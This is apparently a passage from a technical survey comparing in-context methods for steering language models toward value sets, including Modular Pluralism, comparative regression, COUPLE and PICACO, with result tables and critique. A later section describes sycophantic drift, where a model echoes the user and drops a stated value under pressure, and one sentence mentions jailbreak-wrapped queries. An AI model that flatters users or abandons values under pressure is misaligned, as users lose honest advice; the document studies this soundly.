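Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind in *Modular Pluralism*. They fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on six collections of news and social media text with left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning views. Each copy, called a community model, comments on the user's query. A larger main model, whose weights stay unchanged, then uses the comments in one of three modes, which match the three kinds of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues distinguish.

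Suppose one community model is trained on text that expresses tradition and another on text that expresses stimulation. The tradition model's comment advises the user to settle the bakery's future with their parents before replying to the start-up, while the stimulation model's comment advises them to join the start-up.

In Overton mode, the main model receives the query and both comments, with the instruction "Please comment on a given situation with the help of the following passages." It might answer that the user owes their parents a conversation but has good reasons to take the risk.

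In steerable mode, the main model picks the comment that best reflects a requested attribute and bases its answer on that comment. This works for tradition alone but not for tradition and stimulation together, because each comment reflects only one of them.

Distributional mode needs a question with fixed options, such as staying or leaving. The main model produces a probability distribution over the options for each comment, and a weighted average combines them:

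*d* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *d*ᵢ.

Here *d*ᵢ is the distribution with comment *i* in the prompt, and *w*ᵢ is that community's weight, such as its share of the population. If the probability of staying is 0.9 with the tradition comment and 0.2 with the stimulation comment, equal weights give a combined probability of 0.55. Any single answer is still either to stay or to leave, so the balance appears only across many answers. This mode also needs token probabilities, which many black-box services don't provide.

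Only Overton mode tries to put both values in one response, and there it is enough to cover them.

Feng and colleagues measured coverage with Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists the values at stake in various situations. They used a language inference model, which checks whether one text implies another, to estimate how many of these values each response reflected. Overton mode improved coverage over the strongest baseline by 27.8% with Llama 2 13B and 50.3% with ChatGPT, the two main models. These gains are relative to a low starting point, and ChatGPT's responses still covered only about 29% of the listed values, or 38% after Feng and colleagues added community models trained on cultural text from different continents.

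They tested steerable mode on two tasks. In one, the model says whether a given value supports or opposes an action, with or without "either" as a third option. The other, OpinionQA, asks for the most common survey answer in a demographic group. These are the accuracies in per cent for the chat versions of the two models:

| Main model | Task | No added instruction | Prompt asking for diverse values | Modular Pluralism |
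|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Value, three options | 21.0 | 27.9 | 52.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | Value, two options | 34.3 | 39.9 | 71.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | OpinionQA | 44.8 | 45.6 | 50.8 |
| ChatGPT | Value, three options | 60.0 | 65.9 | 73.0 |
| ChatGPT | Value, two options | 84.0 | 85.1 | 85.5 |
| ChatGPT | OpinionQA | 53.1 | 48.9 | 56.4 |

The largest gains came from a model that, without help, did worse than guessing. With ChatGPT, the lead almost disappears when the ambiguous cases are excluded. The models are also old. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) later used the same two datasets to compare ways of training and prompting models to reason. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, consistently did best.

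Regardless of these scores, the modular design is easier to extend than PICACO, which must repeat its search whenever a value is added. When Feng and colleagues added a community model trained on Asian or African cultural text, the main model's answers moved closer to survey results from countries in that region, and its fit to other countries did not get worse.

### Community models and prompt-only imitations

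Later papers sometimes use the name Modular Pluralism for methods without community models. For their comparison with PICACO, Jiang and colleagues prompted the target model itself with one value at a time and then had it combine the comments as in Overton mode. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) instead used the official code and settings of Feng and colleagues. A "Modular Pluralism" score in one of these papers is therefore weak evidence about the method tested in the other.

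The prompt-only version is the more relevant one for value sets. It works with any black-box model, and a developer can add a value by writing one more prompt:

> Give advice that reflects tradition: commitment to the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion.

Imitating a community model with a prompt can lose some of the community's concerns. A community model has learned from a community's text, so its output may include concerns that the main model's would not. A prompt that asks for tradition can draw only on what the target model has already learned about tradition. In their survey, Wu and Bodhwani similarly refuse to treat a synthetic persona as equivalent to a measured population. The loss might be modest for Schwartz's values, since a value such as stimulation has no obvious community whose writing defines it. It would matter more for a value set meant to represent a particular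 religion or region.

### Scoring ready-made responses

Few-shot comparative regression combines scores for separate values arithmetically. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues start with a query and a list of possible responses. For each attribute, which serves as a value here, a separate prompt gives the model a definition and asks it to score all the responses, writing a short reason before each score.

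The prompt also includes five scored examples. Like Spica, the method looks for examples with similar queries, but the five must include every possible score for the attribute so that they work as a rough marking guide.

The developer describes the desired response by a target profile, a list of numbers between 0 and 1. If *ŝ*ₖ(*r*) is the model's score for response *r* on attribute *k*, and *t*ₖ is the target, the distance is

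*d*(*r*) = √(Σₖ (*ŝ*ₖ(*r*) − *t*ₖ)²).

The method picks the response with the smallest distance. With invented scores for the bakery query, where 0.5 means that a response neither supports nor opposes a value, the calculation looks like this:

| Response | Tradition | Stimulation | Distance to (1, 1) | Distance to (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the bakery now | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
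| Take the job for good | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Take the job for a year, then return | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

A user who wants both values gets the year away. A user who wants tradition and has no preference about stimulation gets the bakery. Serving the second user requires no further calls, because the scores stay the same and only the target changes. But the method can't generate the year away itself. If the list contained only the first two responses, the first user would get the advice to take over the bakery, which is a poor match for what they asked for.

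Adams and colleagues built two benchmarks from existing datasets. The first dataset, the Moral Integrity Corpus, pairs morally loaded questions from Reddit with chatbot responses. Three annotators linked each response to the six moral foundations. For each foundation, Adams and colleagues counted +1 for every annotator who marked the response as agreeing with it, −1 for disagreeing and 0 otherwise, then rescaled the sum from the range −3 to 3 to the range 0 to 1. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, has two responses to each request, with human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Apart from correctness, these are the helpful values in PICACO's value sets.

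A choice counts as correct if the chosen response is also the closest to the target according to the human labels. Adams and colleagues compared their method with a single prompt that describes the whole profile and asks the model to choose. The table gives the average accuracy (%) over 60 target profiles for the moral benchmark and 50 for HelpSteer2. Each decision or score used five samples from the model.

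| Benchmark | Model | One prompt for the whole profile | Each attribute scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama 3.3 70B | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.2 3B | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 68.4 |

Guessing would get about 50% on HelpSteer2, so neither method is very accurate, and even the 70-billion-parameter model stays below 60% on the moral questions. Separate scoring is still more accurate in every comparison, and the effect of adding attributes resembles the instruction bottleneck. The single prompt became less accurate as Adams and colleagues added attributes to the target, and did no better than chance with all five HelpSteer2 attributes, while separate scoring stayed above chance for every number of attributes.

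The examples don't explain this gap. When Adams and colleagues also gave the single prompt five worked examples, its accuracy changed by between −2.6 and +0.3 points. It is unclear whether the benefit comes from the separate calls or from the distance rule, because the single prompt has to weigh the attributes and choose a response, while the separate prompts only produce scores. Scoring all the attributes in one call and then applying the same distance rule would help distinguish these explanations.

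The results for extreme targets give some support to the distance rule. The single prompt did poorly when the target was low on every attribute, probably because training makes models favour helpful and moral answers. Separate scoring was about equally accurate for high and low targets. A model can identify a response as opposing care even if it tends not to choose such responses.

### COUPLE and target profiles

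*Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a target profile, but its method, COUPLE, writes a new response. The profile gives each value a priority from 1 to 5. At 1 the response opposes the value, at 2 it leaves the value out, at 3 it mentions the value without giving it a real role, at 4 the value helps shape the response, and at 5 the value is central.

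COUPLE uses a simple causal model in which values lead to concepts and concepts lead to the response. A concept is a short phrase that states what a value implies for the question. For a bakery user whose profile has tradition at 5 and stimulation at 4, the method would work as follows:

1. Attribution. The model answers the query in the ordinary way and, say, recommends the start-up. Another call extracts the concepts behind this answer, such as "a new city offers growth that the bakery cannot." A further call infers the priorities that would have led to them, perhaps stimulation 5 and tradition 1.
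2. Intervention. These priorities differ from the target, so COUPLE replaces them with 5 for tradition and 4 for stimulation. Causal theory writes this as do(*V* = *v*), which means setting a variable by hand instead of observing it.
3. Prediction. The model considers whether the values are compatible, opposed or unrelated, and which has priority. It then writes a new concept for each one, such as "the bakery should stay in the family" and "a year elsewhere brings new skills home." A last call turns the concepts into a response, using the original answer as a guide.

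The reasoning is counterfactual because the model works out what this particular answer would have been if the values behind it had been different.

COUPLE asks the model to plan one concept for each value, but its prompts list all the values together instead of giving each value its own call. Guo and colleagues do this because they object to methods that treat values as independent, since the right thing to say about stimulation may depend on how much the user cares about tradition.

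The prompt for new concepts tells the model to weaken the link between a concept and its value if an opposed value has a high priority. This works in one of the paper's examples, on banning homeschooling, where self-direction has priority 5 and conformity 1. But for a bakery user with both values at 5, it would weaken the links for both concepts.

"Causal model" is also a generous name, because a language model judges how values affect responses and nobody estimates these effects from data. Guo and colleagues defend this as a principled simulation of counterfactual reasoning. As a check, they set unrelated values to "important" in 100 cases, and the error rose only from 1.28 to 1.33. We would expect such a small increase from a good causal model, but an ordinary prompt might ignore irrelevant values just as well.

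### How much of COUPLE works by prompting

Guo and colleagues tested COUPLE as a pure prompting method on GPT-4.1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. One test set, Touché23-ValueEval, has 396 opinion questions, which they paired with 15 Schwartz profiles based on surveys of real countries and groups. The other, DailyDilemma, has 1,360 moral dilemmas with two profiles each. They considered at most the five most relevant values per question. A judge model inferred the priorities in each response, and the rank correlation measures how well their order matches the target, where 1 is a perfect match.

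| Target model | Test | List of target priorities | Tree of Thought | Plan and Solve | COUPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Touché | 0.620 | 0.752 | 0.618 | 0.778 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | DailyDilemma | 0.611 | 0.663 | 0.632 | 0.848 |
| o3-mini | Touché | 0.649 | 0.641 | 0.581 | 0.742 |
| o3-mini | DailyDilemma | 0.628 | 0.627 | 0.655 | 0.724 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Touché | 0.708 | 0.698 | 0.548 | 0.798 |
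| DeepSeek-R1 | DailyDilemma | 0.729 | 0.783 | 0.845 | 0.928 |

Tree of Thought writes several candidate responses and refines the best one, and Plan and Solve makes a plan before answering. COUPLE beats both in every row of the results table.

Guo and colleagues also report the mean absolute error, the average gap between target and inferred priorities, and COUPLE has the lowest error for all three models. But the Touché errors can't fit this definition. Two priorities between 1 and 5 can differ by at most 4, yet the error for GPT-4.1-mini without any value instructions reaches 5.49 on one profile. The figures may be totals over several values. If so, the ranking of the methods could still be right, but COUPLE's error of 1.43 would not mean that a typical value is 1.43 points off.

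The judge is also a concern, because it uses the same scoring criteria that COUPLE's prompts contain. Under these criteria, a response should leave out any value with a priority of 2. A model given only "security: 2" might reasonably mention security briefly and get a lower score for it. Some of COUPLE's lead over the plain list may therefore come from having the criteria in its prompts. However, human annotators also preferred COUPLE's responses. Three annotators with a background in psychology compared 200 pairs of GPT-4.1-mini responses, and COUPLE won 64% and lost 10% against the plain list. Against Plan and Solve, it won 44% and lost 18%.

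Ablation results suggest that the causal model matters more than the counterfactual step, in which the language model revises its original response. Without the causal model, GPT-4.1-mini's correlation on DailyDilemma fell from 0.848 to 0.548. When GPT-4.1-mini kept the causal model but wrote a new response instead of revising the original, the correlation fell only to 0.752, and on Touché it barely changed (0.779 compared with 0.778). A developer who wants a cheaper method could skip the original response, ask the model for a concept for each value and have it write the response from those concepts.

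With small open models, prompting alone is less reliable. On DailyDilemma, COUPLE still beat the other prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On Touché, its correlation was slightly higher than Plan and Solve's with Llama (0.534 to 0.513) but lower with Qwen (0.408 to 0.513). Guo and colleagues got better results on both tests by fine-tuning the small models on COUPLE reasoning generated by a strong model, though this is no longer in-context alignment.

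### What the combining step can lose

Separate calls keep a value from being left out only until the results are combined. In Overton mode, the main model reads all the comments in one prompt and writes one response, the same setup that caused the instruction bottleneck. This prompt is longer than a list of values, and the model can omit a comment as easily as it can omit a value from a list.

Feng and colleagues checked whether each community model's comment implied at least one sentence of the final response, and on average only 51.2% of comments did. The rate was higher for the social media models (57.7%) than for the news models (44.7%). Of the sentences in the responses, 33.8% did not follow from any comment, so the main model had added them.

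If comments survived independently at this average rate, both would survive for about 26% of two-value sets, and all four for about 7% of four-value sets. Independence is a rough assumption, but the estimates show why a combining step that seems tolerable for one comment could be a serious problem for a value set.

The 51.2% also needs careful interpretation, because the test works for a summary that reports views side by side but is too strict for a response that integrates them. "Take the job for a year and then come back" reflects both tradition and stimulation, but it follows from neither value's comment, so the test would count it as new content and both comments as lost.

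Integration is also hard because each comment addresses only one value. The advice in the tradition comment is for the user to talk to their parents, and the advice in the stimulation comment is to go. Neither comment covers how long the user might stay away or whether the start-up would accept a fixed term, so the main model has to find a compromise without their help. A single prompt containing both values lets the model consider them together from the start. COUPLE keeps that advantage and adds a written plan, but its last call also has to turn a list of concepts into one response, and could leave out a concept.

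The distance includes every value's score, so no value is left out, but high scores on the other values can still outweigh a low score on one. Suppose the target is 1 on all eight helpful and harmless values. A response that scores 1 on seven of them and 0 on fairness has a distance of 1. A response that scores 0.6 on everything has a distance of 1.13, so the method picks the unfair response. With only two values, the method would pick the balanced response, because (0.6, 0.6) has a distance of 0.57 and (1, 0) has a distance of 1. As with summed scores, a minimum score for each value would prevent the method from picking the unfair response.

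Methods that write the response could check whether it reflects the intended values. COUPLE's attribution step already infers which values a response reflects, but the published procedure ends once it produces the new response. Running attribution again on that response, and rewriting it if it misses an intended value, would catch at least the failures that the judge can detect.

### What separate calls cost

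The number of calls for one query depends on the method and, in some cases, on the size of the value set:

| Method | Two values | Eight values | How the results come together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared prompt | 1 | 1 | The model writes one response |
| Prompt-only Modular Pluralism | 3 | 9 | The model summarises the comments |
| Few-shot comparative regression | 2 | 8 | A distance rule picks an existing response |
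| COUPLE | 5 | 5 | The model writes from a list of concepts |

Sampling each score five times, as Adams and colleagues do for their best results, raises comparative regression to 10 and 40 calls. COUPLE was tested on at most five values, so its figure for eight is an extrapolation. The methods rank differently on waiting time because calls for separate values can run at the same time. A user of prompt-only Modular Pluralism therefore waits for two stages, while COUPLE's five calls depend on one another and can't all run at once.

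PICACO, by contrast, generates about 1.5 million responses during its initial search but needs only one call per query afterwards. For a set of four values, prompt-only Modular Pluralism makes four more calls per query than PICACO does after the search, so PICACO would need fewer calls overall after about 375,000 queries. This estimate ignores differences in length, but its order of magnitude is useful. Below that volume, or when the value set keeps changing, separate calls require less compute.

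### Keeping the disagreement visible

A compromise such as the year away can reflect both values and still hide the conflict between them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) attributes this to incentives. Developers could combine judgements in ways that preserve disagreement and minority views, but the need for consistent, easy-to-use products tends to favour a single coherent answer. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) draws on political philosophers such as Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls to argue that real value conflict should be visible. It applies this requirement to the whole conversation. A system should not cover up a disagreement by echoing the user, and it should be able to hold a different view under pressure. When it changes its position, the user should be able to tell whether it had a reason or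 was just giving in.

Separate calls make the first part of this fairly easy, because the conflicting advice already exists in writing. A developer could change the instruction for the final call:

> Here are two pieces of advice, one based on tradition and one on stimulation. Recommend something that takes both seriously. Then say where they conflict and what the user would give up by following your recommendation.

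Comparative regression is a more mechanical version, since a developer can show the user the scores and reasons for each option, including those that weren't chosen.

The requirement about pressure is harder to meet. If the user replies that they have already decided to leave for good, a sycophantic model may agree and stop mentioning the family. The prompt could include the saved tradition comment at every turn, so that the model doesn't have to carry the value over from earlier turns. It is an open question whether this would work. A test would need conversations of several turns and a judge that can distinguish a considered change of advice from a value dropped without acknowledgement.

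Such a test would also have to show that people really have the disagreement the model presents. Two comments from the same model may exaggerate a conflict or miss what families actually argue about. Wu and Bodhwani found only four works on Overton pluralism that compared a model's coverage with the views of a defined human population, and none that did so separately for countries or subgroups.

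## How well the methods do across different sets of values

Jiang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these methods. They tested a plain instruction, a persona, handwritten demonstrations, a prompt-only version of Modular Pluralism, OPRO and PICACO on the same queries, and had the same judge score the responses. Scores from separate papers are much harder to compare because each paper uses its own judge, definitions and scale.

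### How a response becomes a score

The comparison covers five value sets: the two Schwartz sets (Confucian and modern liberal), the four helpful values, the four harmless values, and all eight helpful and harmless values together. For each set, Jiang and colleagues used 800 test queries that they had not used in the search for prompts. The queries for the Schwartz sets include letters to the ethics column of *The New York Times Magazine*, unfinished sentences, and questions designed to bring out values. Many of the other queries come from datasets meant to provoke harmful answers.

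The target model answers each query nine times. GPT-4o, the main judge model, then rates each response from 1 to 5 on every value and gives a short reason for each rating. For a set of four values, one method's conformity score is based on 7,200 responses and 28,800 ratings. The judge rates all the values in a single call, so its rating on one value may affect its ratings on the others.

Ratings of (5, 1) and (3, 3) have the same average, so a comparison also needs a measure of balance. The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation of the ratings by their mean. For (5, 1), the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 3, so the coefficient is about 0.67. For (3, 3), it is 0. A response rated (1, 1) also gets 0, so the coefficient is useful only together with the average. Jiang and colleagues report it for one experiment, in which they increased the number of helpful and harmless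 values from two to eight. PICACO stayed more balanced than the plain instruction and Modular Pluralism.

### Correcting for superficial mentions

A judge can give high ratings to a response that only names the values. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo completed the sentence "When my interactions are compassionate..." With a persona prompt, it wrote that such interactions uphold benevolence, conformity, tradition and security and create a harmonious environment. The ratings for the four values were 10, 8, 7 and 9, apparently on a ten-point scale. With PICACO, it wrote about building connections through kindness and respect, and the ratings were 10, 6, 3 and 6.

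For the Schwartz sets, Jiang and colleagues therefore also have a judge rate how relevant each response is to the query, from 1 to 5. The final score is

conformity × relevance / 5.

Suppose a response to the bakery query says only that tradition and stimulation both matter deeply. If it scores 4 for conformity and 2 for relevance, its final score is 1.6. The suggestion of a year away would keep its full conformity score of 4 if it scored 5 for relevance.

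The correction changes which prompts look best. These are the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo on the Confucian set, with the conformity column calculated from the published scores for each value:

| Prompt | Conformity | Relevance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 3.445 | 4.95 | 3.411 |
| Names of the values | 3.765 | 4.39 | 3.306 |
| Names, with a request to reason first | 4.068 | 3.73 | 3.034 |
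| PICACO | 3.946 | 4.80 | 3.788 |

Naming the values made the responses reflect them more, but it reduced relevance so much that the final score fell below that of a model with no instruction. Asking the model to reason first gave the highest conformity and the lowest final score of the four.

The conformity score clearly needs some correction, but correcting it with a relevance rating favours PICACO, because the copying penalty in PICACO's search targets much the same fault. Jiang and colleagues gave OPRO only the conformity part of the score to optimise, so an OPRO search that also received relevance ratings would be a fairer comparison.

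### The main comparison

The table gives the final scores for six of the eleven methods, with the highest score in each row in bold. "Plain" means the names of the values for the Schwartz sets and short instructions based on the values' definitions for the other sets. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because only the Schwartz scores include the relevance correction.

| Target model and value set | No instruction | Plain | URIAL | Modular Pluralism | OPRO | PICACO |
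|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | | | | | | |
| Confucianism | 3.411 | 3.306 | 3.622 | 3.567 | 3.713 | **3.788** |
| Modern liberalism | 2.661 | 2.728 | 3.030 | 3.036 | 2.961 | **3.135** |
| Helpful and harmless | 3.891 | 4.082 | 4.097 | 4.245 | **4.286** | 4.257 |
| Helpful | 3.891 | 4.247 | 4.164 | 4.236 | **4.287** | **4.287** |
| Harmless | 3.891 | 4.032 | 4.087 | **4.177** | 4.153 | 4.173 |
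| Llama-3.1-8B | | | | | | |
| Confucianism | 3.288 | 3.164 | **3.530** | 3.427 | 3.437 | 3.471 |
| Modern liberalism | 2.671 | 2.653 | **3.030** | 2.973 | 2.925 | 2.987 |
| Helpful and harmless | 3.978 | 3.977 | 4.085 | 3.793 | **4.114** | 4.110 |
| Helpful | 3.978 | 3.952 | 4.079 | 4.025 | 4.104 | **4.118** |
| Harmless | 3.978 | 3.989 | 4.073 | 3.940 | 4.095 | **4.112** |

PICACO is the most consistent method, ranking first or tying for first in five of the ten rows and second in the other five. But it scores lower than OPRO on the combined set with both models, and lower than URIAL on both Schwartz sets with Llama. URIAL needs no search, so on those two sets it would give a developer using Llama better results with less computation.

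URIAL's results also help explain why PICACO outperforms the plain instruction, which has no demonstrations. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on the Confucian set, PICACO scores 0.377 higher than no instruction, and URIAL scores 0.211 higher. On modern liberalism, the gains are 0.474 for PICACO and 0.369 for URIAL. A few good demonstrations and a careful instruction therefore seem to provide most of the benefit.

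Jiang and colleagues also publish the value and relevance ratings behind the Schwartz totals in the table. For both sets and every target model, the ratings listed under OPRO produce the totals listed under Modular Pluralism, and vice versa, so one of the tables must have the two names switched. PICACO still scores higher than both, but it is unclear which of the two does better on these sets.

### Which values account for the gains

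The three sets of helpful and harmless values are less distinct than they look, because Jiang and colleagues score all three on all eight values, even when the prompt asks for only four. A model with no instruction therefore gets the same score in all three rows, and a prompt for harmlessness can improve its score by making responses longer.

The harmless values also leave little room for improvement. With the harm ratings reversed so that 5 is best, GPT-3.5-Turbo scores between 4.88 and 4.96 on them without any instruction. PICACO raises the model's average on the combined set from 3.891 to 4.257, with 77% of this gain coming from complexity and verbosity and 6% from the four harmless values.

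Llama's results on the same set are more worrying:

| Value | No instruction | PICACO |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.45 | 4.14 |
| Complexity | 1.73 | 3.10 |
| Verbosity | 2.81 | 3.25 |
| Helpfulness | 3.34 | 3.08 |
| Non-toxicity | 4.92 | 4.90 |
| Fairness | 4.88 | 4.84 |
| Information safety | 4.90 | 4.84 |
| Responsible uses | 4.80 | 4.74 |
| Average | 3.98 | 4.11 |

Scores for six of the eight values fell, and the average rose only because the responses became more complex and more detailed. The drops in the harmlessness scores are small enough to be noise, but the drops in coherence and helpfulness are harder to dismiss. The coefficient of variation also hides these drops, improving from 0.29 to 0.19 because the lowest score rose and most of the high ones fell. A developer needs to compare the score for each value with its score without a prompt.

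On modern liberalism, scores are weakest for hedonism. PICACO roughly doubled GPT-3.5-Turbo's hedonism score, from 1.26 to 2.51, but this was still well below its universalism score, which rose from 4.04 to 4.41. The overall score is a poor indicator of whether a response reflects hedonism at all.

### How large and how stable the differences are

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the differences were statistically significant for GPT-3.5-Turbo on the two Schwartz sets and the combined set. PICACO scored significantly higher in 29 of 30 comparisons, all except the one with OPRO on the combined set. With 800 queries, even a tiny difference can be significant, so they also report Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference relative to the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. PICACO's advantage over no instruction is large, at 0.83 to 0.91. Its advantage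 over OPRO and Modular Pluralism ranges from 0.17 to 0.40 on the Schwartz sets, and its advantage over Modular Pluralism on the combined set is only 0.05.

These tests compare prompts from single searches, and a new search could change the order. In the searches that used Moonshot-V1-8k as the evaluator, OPRO's result on the combined set fell from 4.286 to 4.214, below PICACO's 4.255. A lead of 0.03 is therefore little evidence that either method is better.

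The advantage also shrinks on unfamiliar queries. Jiang and colleagues took 72 queries from Value Portrait, a benchmark that includes creative writing and replies to online threads, and tested the Schwartz prompts again:

| Prompt | Confucianism | Modern liberalism |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 3.491 | 3.206 |
| Plain | 3.522 | 3.184 |
| URIAL | 2.648 | 2.726 |
| OPRO | 3.530 | 3.262 |
| PICACO | 3.598 | 3.323 |

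PICACO still ranks first, but it gains only about 0.11 over no instruction, roughly a quarter of its gain on the main test. URIAL scores far below the no-instruction baseline. Its handwritten prompt contains instructions to give detailed, value-laden answers in an engaging tone, which may suit a letter to an ethics column much better than a reply in a thread. If that is the reason, the search found instructions that depend less on the type of query. With only 72 queries and no reported significance test, the small gaps at the top of the table could easily be due to chance.

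### Stronger models and fine-tuned models

GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3.1 are several generations old, and a better model may need less guidance from the prompt. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is also old, a prompt that simply named the four Confucian values scored 3.842, the highest of all eleven methods and above PICACO's 3.785. Gemini's relevance rating stayed at 4.78 with this prompt, so Gemini apparently applied the values rather than reciting them, as GPT-3.5-Turbo tended to do. PICACO scored highest with Gemini on modern liberalism, the harmless set and the combined set.

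On the Schwartz sets with o4-mini, where the plain instruction already works well, PICACO still gave the largest improvement. GPT-3.5-Turbo with PICACO scored higher than o4-mini with no instruction, which Jiang and colleagues present as a way to save money. The comparison with o4-mini given a plain instruction also matters to a developer, since adding one costs almost nothing. GPT-4o-mini with a plain instruction scored 3.764 on the Confucian set, nearly the same as GPT-3.5-Turbo's 3.788 after a full PICACO search.

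The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on about 1,500 examples for the Confucian set and 2,000 for the helpful and harmless sets. They left out modern liberalism because they found fewer than 50 suitable examples. One version scored 3.258 on the Confucian set. Another scored 3.777 after training on five times as much data, with the examples paraphrased by a newer model. But on the combined set, the extra data lowered the score from 4.121 to 3.314, below the 3.891 of a model with no fine-tuning or instruction.

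PICACO beat every version, but a drop that large suggests a problem with the data or the training. The experiment supports Jiang and colleagues' point that good training data is hard to find for an arbitrary value set, but it doesn't show how PICACO compares with fine-tuning done well. It also leaves out reinforcement learning and other methods that train on preferences.

No independent group appears to have repeated the PICACO comparison, and none of its target models dates from 2026. The result most likely to change with newer models is how much a long search improves on a plain list of values, and the existing evidence on this is mixed.

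### What the value sets leave out

The scores are little evidence of how well the methods handle conflicting values, because the values in each Schwartz set are mostly neighbours. For the opposed pairs, Jiang and colleagues give example responses but no average scores. The helpful and harmless values conflict on dangerous queries. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues wrapped such queries in a jailbreak, a text designed to get past a model's safeguards. They report that PICACO made GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses less harmful, and more helpful because they explained why the model could not answer.

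The tests also measure less than the names of the Schwartz sets suggest. Jiang and colleagues derive the Confucian set from five traditional virtues. They map *ren* to benevolence, and *li*, which covers ritual and proper social behaviour, to tradition. They map *yi* to conformity, although they describe it as moral judgement that goes beyond following rules. They map *zhi* (knowing what is right) and *xin* (reliability) together to security, reasoning that all the virtues contribute to a stable society. Someone committed to *yi* might refuse to conform when the rules are unjust, but a response that recommended refusing could lose points.

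A high score on this set shows a match with Schwartz's definitions, not with the views of people who live by Confucian ideas. Wu and Bodhwani count a work as evidence about a population only if it measures success against people from that population. Of the 70 works they examine, 29 meet this and their other criteria.

### What happens after the first response

Jiang and colleagues score single responses, but a user who asks for advice will probably reply. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering lasts over ten turns. A system prompt instructed an assistant model to favour one value from an opposed pair (self-direction and security, or universalism and power). A second model played a user who pushed for the same value or the opposite one. The assistants were Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, so this test doesn't cover the newest models either.

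Liscio and colleagues measured the values with a linear probe, a classifier that estimates which Schwartz values are present from a model's internal activations. They standardised the scores for the two values being compared and tracked the gap between them. Without steering, all three models leaned towards self-direction over security and universalism over power. When the assistant and the user pushed towards opposite values, the side that matched this default usually prevailed. Effects that looked successful early on often faded or reversed.

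For example, when the prompt told the 70-billion-parameter Llama to favour security and the user pushed for self-direction, the gap between the two values moved 1.35 standard deviations towards self-direction from the first turn to the last. It moved 0.89 the same way even when the user also wanted security. Liscio and colleagues then had a judge model check for drift and add a reminder to the conversation when it found any. With reminders, the shift fell to 0.30 when the user pushed for self-direction, but was 0.92 when the user wanted security. Reminders made almost no difference with Qwen3-14B when the prompt told it to favour power and the user favoured universalism.

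The probe is only moderately accurate, with an F1 score of about 0.6, and a change in a model's activations may not be visible in its text. The experiment also didn't test asking for both values of a pair in one prompt. But if a default preference pulls a conversation towards one side, answers that start out balanced could easily become one-sided by the tenth.

### Whether another judge would agree

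GPT-4o-mini, which scores responses during PICACO's search, and GPT-4o, the main judge, both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that the search can exploit. Jiang and colleagues run three checks for this. In one, they search with Moonshot so that the scorer and the judge come from different companies, and PICACO still averages 3.719 over three sets of values, compared with OPRO's 3.662.

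Jiang and colleagues also rescored five methods with three target models, keeping the same prompts but replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge. Among these five methods, PICACO comes first or ties for first in only 6 of 15 combinations of model and value set when DeepSeek is the judge, compared with 11 when GPT-4o is. Jiang and colleagues still conclude that PICACO's superiority holds "across most dimensions."

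Switching the judge from GPT-4o to DeepSeek most changes the results for the prompt that names the values and asks the model to reason first. With Gemini on the Confucian set, GPT-4o scores this prompt slightly below PICACO (3.749 versus 3.785), but DeepSeek scores it higher (3.995 versus 3.666). The same reversal occurs on modern liberalism. DeepSeek may be more lenient about superficial mentions, but we can't tell because its published scores combine conformity and relevance. DeepSeek also did not rescore URIAL or the plain instruction, which both beat PICACO in some of the original tests.

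For the last check, three people scored GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses to 10% of the test queries for the Schwartz sets:

| Method | Confucianism | Modern liberalism |
|---|---|---|
| Names, with a request to reason first | 2.928 | 2.794 |
| URIAL with model-written demonstrations | 3.517 | 2.987 |
| Modular Pluralism | 3.458 | 3.145 |
| OPRO | 3.585 | 3.029 |
| PICACO | 3.674 | 3.186 |

PICACO ranks first on both the Confucian and modern liberalism value sets, and people agree with GPT-4o that the reasoning prompt does badly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, averages 0.93 between the people and GPT-4o on the Confucian set and 0.88 on the modern liberalism set. Among the people alone, it is 0.94 and 0.79, respectively.

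The human ratings are the best evidence that the main results do not just reflect GPT-4o's preferences. But the raters followed instructions adapted from the judge's own prompts, so the study shows that people and GPT-4o apply the same criteria in the same way, not that the criteria are right. Jiang and colleagues also don't report the raters' cultural backgrounds or how much the raters care about the values they scored.

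Agreement between judge models is weaker evidence than it seems. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five judge models with three human raters on 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. These are the average correlations between pairs of raters:

| Criterion | Two judge models | Two people | A judge model and a person |
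|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

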